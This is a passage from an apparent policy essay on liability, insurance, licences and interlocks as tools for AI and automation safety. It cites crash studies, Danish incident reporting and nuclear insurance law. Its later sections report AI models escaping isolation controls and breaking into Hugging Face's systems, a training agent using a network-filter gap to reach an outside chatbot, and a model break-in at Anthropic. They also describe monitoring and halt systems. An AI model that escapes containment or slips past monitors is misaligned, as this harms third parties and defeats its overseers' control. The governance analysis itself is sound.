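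A study of commercial drivers gives some direct support. Jennifer Bell and colleagues (2017) fitted cameras and sensors to 315 vehicles at two companies. Some drivers saw a warning light in the cab when they braked or turned too harshly. Others also watched recordings of their own risky driving with a supervisor, who coached them. A control group got no feedback. The lights alone made no significant difference, but lights and coaching together cut the odds of risky driving to about half those in the control group.

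The coaching may have worked because drivers knew somebody would look at the recordings, or because it taught them to drive better. The study can't separate these explanations. It also measured risky driving rather than crashes, and its participants were driving the whole time. Still, it is closer than any malpractice study to what Uber could have done with the cameras it already had.

### When blame suppresses reports

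Punishment can also make a system more dangerous, because people who fear it may hide their mistakes. Engstrom notes that many experts think malpractice liability has this effect on doctors. The clearest figures come from Danish air traffic control.

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own errors risked punishment and press coverage. That year, Parliament required controllers and other aviation staff to report incidents, but it also required the authorities to keep the reports confidential and protected anyone who reported within 72 hours from punishment. The protection didn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs.

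Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in the year after it started, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who described the change from inside Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company. Controllers are very unlikely to have made 65 times as many mistakes, so nearly all of the increase must have come from kinds of incidents that had previously gone unreported.

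Denmark's reform had no comparison group, and removing blame was not the only change. The law also made it an offence not to report a mistake, and Naviair set up a new system for handling reports. Sanctions therefore moved from making a mistake to concealing one, which people can avoid much more easily. The number of reports also can't tell us whether flying became safer, because that depends on whether someone reads them and fixes the problems. Serious accidents were already too rare for a small country to measure a change.

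The lesson applies well to operators, because they often see failures that nobody else does. Mara had noticed two near-collisions before the robot broke a man's leg. Under a rule like Denmark's, she would have had to report them and could have done so safely. The user of a software agent may be the only person who knows that the agent nearly deleted a client's files.

Developers often have logs, so they depend less on self-reporting than Naviair did. But a log only helps if someone recognises the problem in it. In the robot's log, the near-collisions might look like a routine trip past some packaging.

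### Partly automated cars

Studies of automated vehicles in ordinary use provide more evidence about the machines and their safeguards than about liability. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, and its sister organisation compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars that could keep themselves in the centre of a lane with rates for similar cars that had only simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking. They found no convincing evidence that the additional automation prevented crashes.

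Drivers in both groups were legally responsible for watching the road, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of liability. It does show that putting a liable human in charge of a capable machine doesn't guarantee greater safety. The main weakness of such studies is that researchers usually know whether a car had the feature but not whether the driver was using it.

Attention reminders have had mixed results as well. In another study from the Institute, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for four weeks. They learned to respond quickly to reminders, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else. They had apparently learned to touch the wheel when reminded, but not to watch the road more. The study was small and had no control group, but it fits the laboratory finding that accountability for a narrow goal doesn't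 improve supervision in general.

Tesla's December 2023 recall, which added more prominent alerts to Autopilot, could have been a useful natural experiment. Four months later, American regulators opened an investigation into whether it had worked, after finding at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. The new alerts didn't prevent every crash, but to know whether they prevented any, we would need the number of miles people drove with Autopilot before and after the update.

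### Cars with no driver to blame

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis through June 2026 and found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. This suggests that personal liability is not essential to road safety, since these cars have no driver who could fear a lawsuit or a prison sentence.

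But we can't tell from the figure how much liability contributes. Waymo removed the driver along with the driver's liability, which also eliminated driver tiredness, drinking and phone use. The cars also have sensors that cover every direction and software that isn't subject to boredom. Any of these could explain a large reduction in crashes.

Waymo and its wealthy parent company, Alphabet, can still be made to pay for the injuries their cars cause, and regulators can restrict their permits. A serious crash would also bring terrible publicity. This pressure may be why the cars are safe, in which case the figure is evidence that liability on developers works, but Waymo's engineers might have built an equally safe car without it. Waymo has never operated under a rule that protected it from lawsuits, so there is no comparison to show which explanation is right.

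To isolate the effect of operator liability, researchers would need to compare operators who supervise the same machine, with the same workload and cameras, under different liability rules. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act may allow an approximate comparison when it takes full effect, but the people it protects from prosecution will no longer have to watch the road, so their duties will change along with their liability. Researchers could learn more from a state that shifted liability from safety drivers to their employers without changing the drivers' duties. They could then compare how often drivers in that state and its neighbours looked away from the road, which would not require waiting for enough deaths to analyse.

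## Irreversible harm and harm that outruns accountability

Field studies need large numbers of accidents, so researchers can't use them to study harms that are very rare, very large or impossible to undo. The best evidence on those harms comes from economic theory, a few unusual legal regimes such as the one for nuclear power, and AI companies that halted some of their own work in 2026.

An irreversible harm is one that no later payment, repair or correction can undo. Courts act only after a harm, but liability can still prevent some irreversible harms, because deterrence depends on what people expect before they act. For example, the law deters some people from killing because they can foresee a prison sentence.

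An irreversible harm like Elaine Herzberg's death cannot be compensated, since no payment could bring her back. This can weaken deterrence indirectly if courts undervalue what the victim lost. In most American states, damages for a wrongful death mainly cover the survivors' losses and leave out what the life was worth to the person who died. Legislators could restore the usual deterrent with higher damages or a criminal penalty.

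### When the threat fails

Other features of a harm do more to defeat deterrence:

- *Nobody can pay for it.* The judgment-proof problem affects even the richest companies if the harm is large enough.
- *No court or claimant survives.* Lawsuits give a developer no reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy the legal system, though its managers have the same reason as everyone else to fear the disaster itself.
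- *Nobody can trace the cause.* If a software agent quietly corrupts medical records and patients get the wrong doses years later, their families may never learn why. Even with complete logs, Anthropic took until August 2026 to find a break-in that one of its models had carried out in January.
- *Events move too fast for a choice.* An operator with half a second to act has no time to think about a lawsuit. The threat can still affect earlier choices, such as a manager's decision to give Mara twelve screens.
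- *There is no second trial.* Courts learn from accidents what reasonable care is, and insurers learn what to charge. If the first accident is a catastrophe, these lessons come too late.

The Tempe crash was irreversible but had almost none of these features. Uber could pay, the family could make a claim, a camera had recorded the operator, and she had started streaming a programme long before the emergency. A software agent that spread to thousands of companies' computers and wiped them within minutes could have several of them.

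### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that irreversibility gives people a reason to wait, even if they don't mind taking risks. They considered a natural area that a developer could build on now or later. If she leaves it alone this year, she can still build next year, but once she builds, she can't get the wilderness back. Waiting lets her learn more before she decides, and economists call this benefit "option value".

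Suppose a developer has a new autonomous system. Deploying it brings a gain of 10, but there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe and causes an irreversible loss of 80. Waiting costs 2 and reveals whether the system is safe, so the developer can abandon it if it isn't. The developer can pay at most 20 in damages.

| | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2 | 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 |
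| Wait and find out | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |

Society does better if the developer waits, but the developer deploys. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would not reveal the problem, because deploying now has a positive value even for society, though a lower one than waiting.

Even if the developer couldn't pay for the whole loss, waiting would be the better option for it too if it expected to pay more than 30. Competition raises this threshold. If waiting cost the developer 5 because a rival would take some of its customers, it would choose to wait only if it expected to pay more than 60.

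The case for waiting also depends on the loss being hard to undo. If someone could fully undo it for 15, deploying now would be worth 8.5, and waiting for the test would have little benefit.

Real tests are less reliable than the one in the example. If the test caught only half of unsafe systems, waiting would be worth 3.5, still better than 2. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the test catches fewer than two unsafe systems in seven. Some dangers may also appear only after many people start using a system, in which case the developer could learn more from a small first deployment than from another month in the laboratory.

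### Punishing danger before any harm

One way to act earlier is to punish people for creating a danger, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Rafaela Vasquez was eventually convicted of such an offence, endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. She came to court only because someone died, but in principle a prosecutor could have charged her after an uneventful trip.

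Under such a law, Idris, who reads messages while the robots are moving, could face the same penalty as Mara, who does the same and is unlucky. This is fairer if Zimmerman is right that the two are equally to blame. It also allows a fine that deters operators and that most of them could pay. An operator who would give up $2,000 a year to avoid having to stay attentive would stay attentive if she otherwise faced a 50% yearly chance of a $5,000 fine.

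Endangerment laws work less well against a developer whose system has a tiny chance of doing enormous harm. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to ten expected deaths, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that this risk is "substantial". The risk may not be "imminent" either, if the system does the harm months after the developer trains it. And a developer that honestly believes its system is safe isn't reckless, even if its belief rests on poor tests.

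Legislators could instead ban specific conduct, such as testing a model's hacking ability without checking that it can't reach the internet. An inspector could identify a violation without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But a law that punished developers for knowing about a danger would give them a reason not to look for one, much as Danish air traffic controllers had a reason to keep quiet about their mistakes before 2001.

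### Charging for disasters in advance

The law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would be impossible. Weil wants courts to "pull forward" liability for that risk by awarding punitive damages against developers after smaller accidents, when a victim can still sue and collect.

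Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million, and that no court could collect anything afterwards. The same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident first, which does $5 million of damage. If the court in the smaller case adds

$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

in punitive damages, the developer's expected payment covers the risk of the disaster. A safety measure that costs $40 million and halves both risks would save the developer only $250,000 in ordinary damages. With the punitive damages it would save about $50 million, so the developer would have a reason to adopt it.

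However, the developer may prevent the small accidents without making the disaster any less likely. A $1 million filter that stopped only the small accidents would save the developer about $100 million, but it would also remove a warning that might have led someone to fix the flaw.

Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He argues that punitive damages should be large when precautions against this kind of accident also tend to reduce the risk of disaster, and small when they don't. The principle is right, but a jury would have to understand a technical relationship that AI researchers still argue about.

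The court would also need a probability for something that has never happened. If one expert put the probability of the disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, the punitive damages in the example would be $10 billion under the first estimate and $10 million under the second. An error could bankrupt a careful company or let a reckless one pay too little.

Existing law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and punitive damages of $1 billion would be 200 times compensation of $5 million. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, whereas Weil would award them without proof of fault. He would also hold AI developers strictly liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares them to people who use dynamite or keep a pet tiger, whom the law already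 holds strictly liable.

The proposal does nothing about a disaster that comes without smaller accidents first. It probably suits misbehaviour that gets gradually worse, such as software agents breaking into one company's systems before they are able to break into a thousand.

### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

Insurance can impose the cost before even a small accident happens, because premiums are due every year. The Texas drilling bonds worked this way. Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's announcement of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

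The closest existing model for very large harms is the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 and has extended until 2065. The owner of a large nuclear reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. There are about 95 such reactors, so the scheme can pay out a little over $16 billion. Companies give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

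The American scheme easily covered Three Mile Island, for which insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs. It could not cover an accident on the scale of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, whose cost the Japanese government has put at more than ¥20 trillion, roughly ten times what the scheme could pay.

Critics call the American limit a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay for the worst accidents. But even without a limit, a company can't pay more than it has. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Fukushima's owner, and the government had to rescue the company. In the deployment example, a limit of 20 didn't make the developer wait, but a limit of 31 would have. A high enough limit may therefore weaken incentives only a little, though nobody knows in advance how high it must be.

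Sharing the cost also gives each company a reason to care how its rivals behave. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. The prospect of paying for another company's accident may have encouraged this, but so did fear of tougher regulation.

AI developers would find such mutual inspection harder because they keep their methods secret from one another. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An outside insurer that signed a confidentiality agreement could see more than a rival could.

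Lawmakers who copied the nuclear scheme would need to change how it assigns liability. The reactor owner's policy also covers designers and suppliers, so victims' claims end up with the owner and its insurers. This is simple for victims, but the same rule for warehouse robots would let the developer of faulty vision software escape the cost. Insurers also have a reason to prevent losses only up to the amount they cover. Without past disasters to study, they would have to guess what premium to charge.

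### Licences and interlocks

A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, which must satisfy an official that a product is safe enough before using it. This check doesn't depend on how much the company could pay in damages or on whether anyone survives to sue. Governments already license nuclear plants, new medicines and aircraft designs.

Developers of the most capable AI models have mostly made these decisions for themselves. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capabilities in certain dangerous areas until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, whereas an applicant for a nuclear licence can't overrule the regulator. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks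 governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment, but an evaluation would work as a licence only if an official could refuse permission.

A technical interlock makes a dangerous action impossible unless some condition holds. The warehouse could fit its aisles with light beams that cut the power to every robot nearby when a person steps in. This would have stopped robot seven even though its software mistook the man for packaging and Mara was looking elsewhere. Interlocks also work when events move too fast for a threat to be useful. The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients overdoses after its manufacturer left out the hardware interlocks used in earlier models and relied on software to prevent them.

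Interlocks can also make a harm reversible. If a software agent can only move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, instead of deleting them, a user who was away when it removed his photographs can still recover them. Actions such as sending emails or spending money are harder to make reversible, because other people act on them.

### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second halt

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have "Critical" hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.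 It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about how the models behaved.

OpenAI also tightened its monitoring. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity.

A month later the new arrangements partly failed. On 20 September an agent in training used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours after the alert to end it by hand, five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows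 for the most serious alerts. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

In November OpenAI set out its revised approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model now passes through three stages, from research to use by OpenAI's own staff to public release, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It trains models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment.

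OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that now stops its research models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the researchers' own programs include no way to stop it. If the system itself fails, the models stop too. This is a sensible design, since Mara's robots would keep running if her stop button failed.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the model. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and the end of the run, and we don't know how much of it a faster switch would have removed. Stopping the model also can't take back a message it has already sent. An agent that can do serious damage in its first few seconds needs a barrier in place before it starts.

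OpenAI made these changes after an embarrassing incident, but without a court order or a known catastrophe. Fear of lawsuits, concern for its reputation and concern for the public may all have contributed. The episode shows that a developer can stop expensive work when it sees a danger, but not that most developers would, or that OpenAI would do so again if a rival were ahead.

Stan describes an American bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Experts doubt that an off switch is enough, because a large model may run in data centres around the world, and its developer may not control them all.

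### How well people can judge risk in advance

Licences, insurance premiums and voluntary pauses all depend on someone judging a risk before the harm occurs. Engineers in some industries present this judgment as a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

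Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed public attempt to judge such risks. Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. It argued separately for reversible and irreversible threats. Its February report had put the risk at "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The commentary also says that a safeguard against help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months, which Anthropic did not notice at the time.

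In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

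Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A model's limited ability is good evidence of safety today, but it will stop being so as models improve, and the case for safety would then depend entirely on the other evidence. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and his co-authors relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it didn't remove anything.

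A separate METR review had better access but reached a similarly mixed result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI systems would take over AI research and speed it up dangerously. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is much less useful if experts can't agree afterwards whether it was crossed.

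In the deployment example, waiting was worthwhile if the test caught more than two in seven unsafe systems. Nobody knows whether today's tests do that for the most dangerous failures, because no known catastrophe has shown what they missed. That uncertainty is a reason to improve the tests during a pause, since a pause in which nobody learns anything costs money and has no benefit.

### The costs of restraint and the place of liability

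Acting in advance can also stop useful systems. Suppose the developer's test catches 80% of unsafe systems but wrongly rejects 40% of safe ones. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 70 − 2 = 2,

the same as deploying without a test. (The 70 is the loss of 80 less the gain of 10.) With any more false rejections, society would do better to take the risk. If the possible loss were 160, however, deploying without a test would be worth −6 and waiting 0.4, so even this poor test would be worth its cost. At 800, the test would let through too much danger, and society would do best not to deploy the system at all.

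Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a regulator who holds them back for a year allows avoidable deaths. The victims are harder to identify than people killed by a robot, so officials may give them too little weight. They matter just as much when a government decides how long a safety review should take.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Competition adds to the pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued, days before OpenAI's August announcement, that it didn't need to pause because its safeguards were good enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing most of the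 risk assessment before the final training run, when changing a plan is cheaper than abandoning a finished model.

Liability avoids some of these drawbacks because it leaves the decision to the developer. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way to govern AI. He disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who expect it mostly to fill gaps until governments regulate properly. He thinks its main advantage is that it makes developers pay for the risks they create for other people.

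Weil's argument is strong for harms that a company can pay for and a victim can trace. It is weaker for the largest catastrophes, where it depends on juries setting the right punitive damages in much smaller cases. A licence or an interlock seems a better main defence against such catastrophes, because it works even if no court ever hears the case.

Liability is still useful alongside such a defence, provided that a licence doesn't protect its holder from lawsuits. An official can order a developer to test a system for known dangers, but may not know about a new one that the developer's engineers noticed last week. If the developer expects to pay for the harm, it has a reason to listen to its engineers and to run the official test properly instead of doing just enough to pass.
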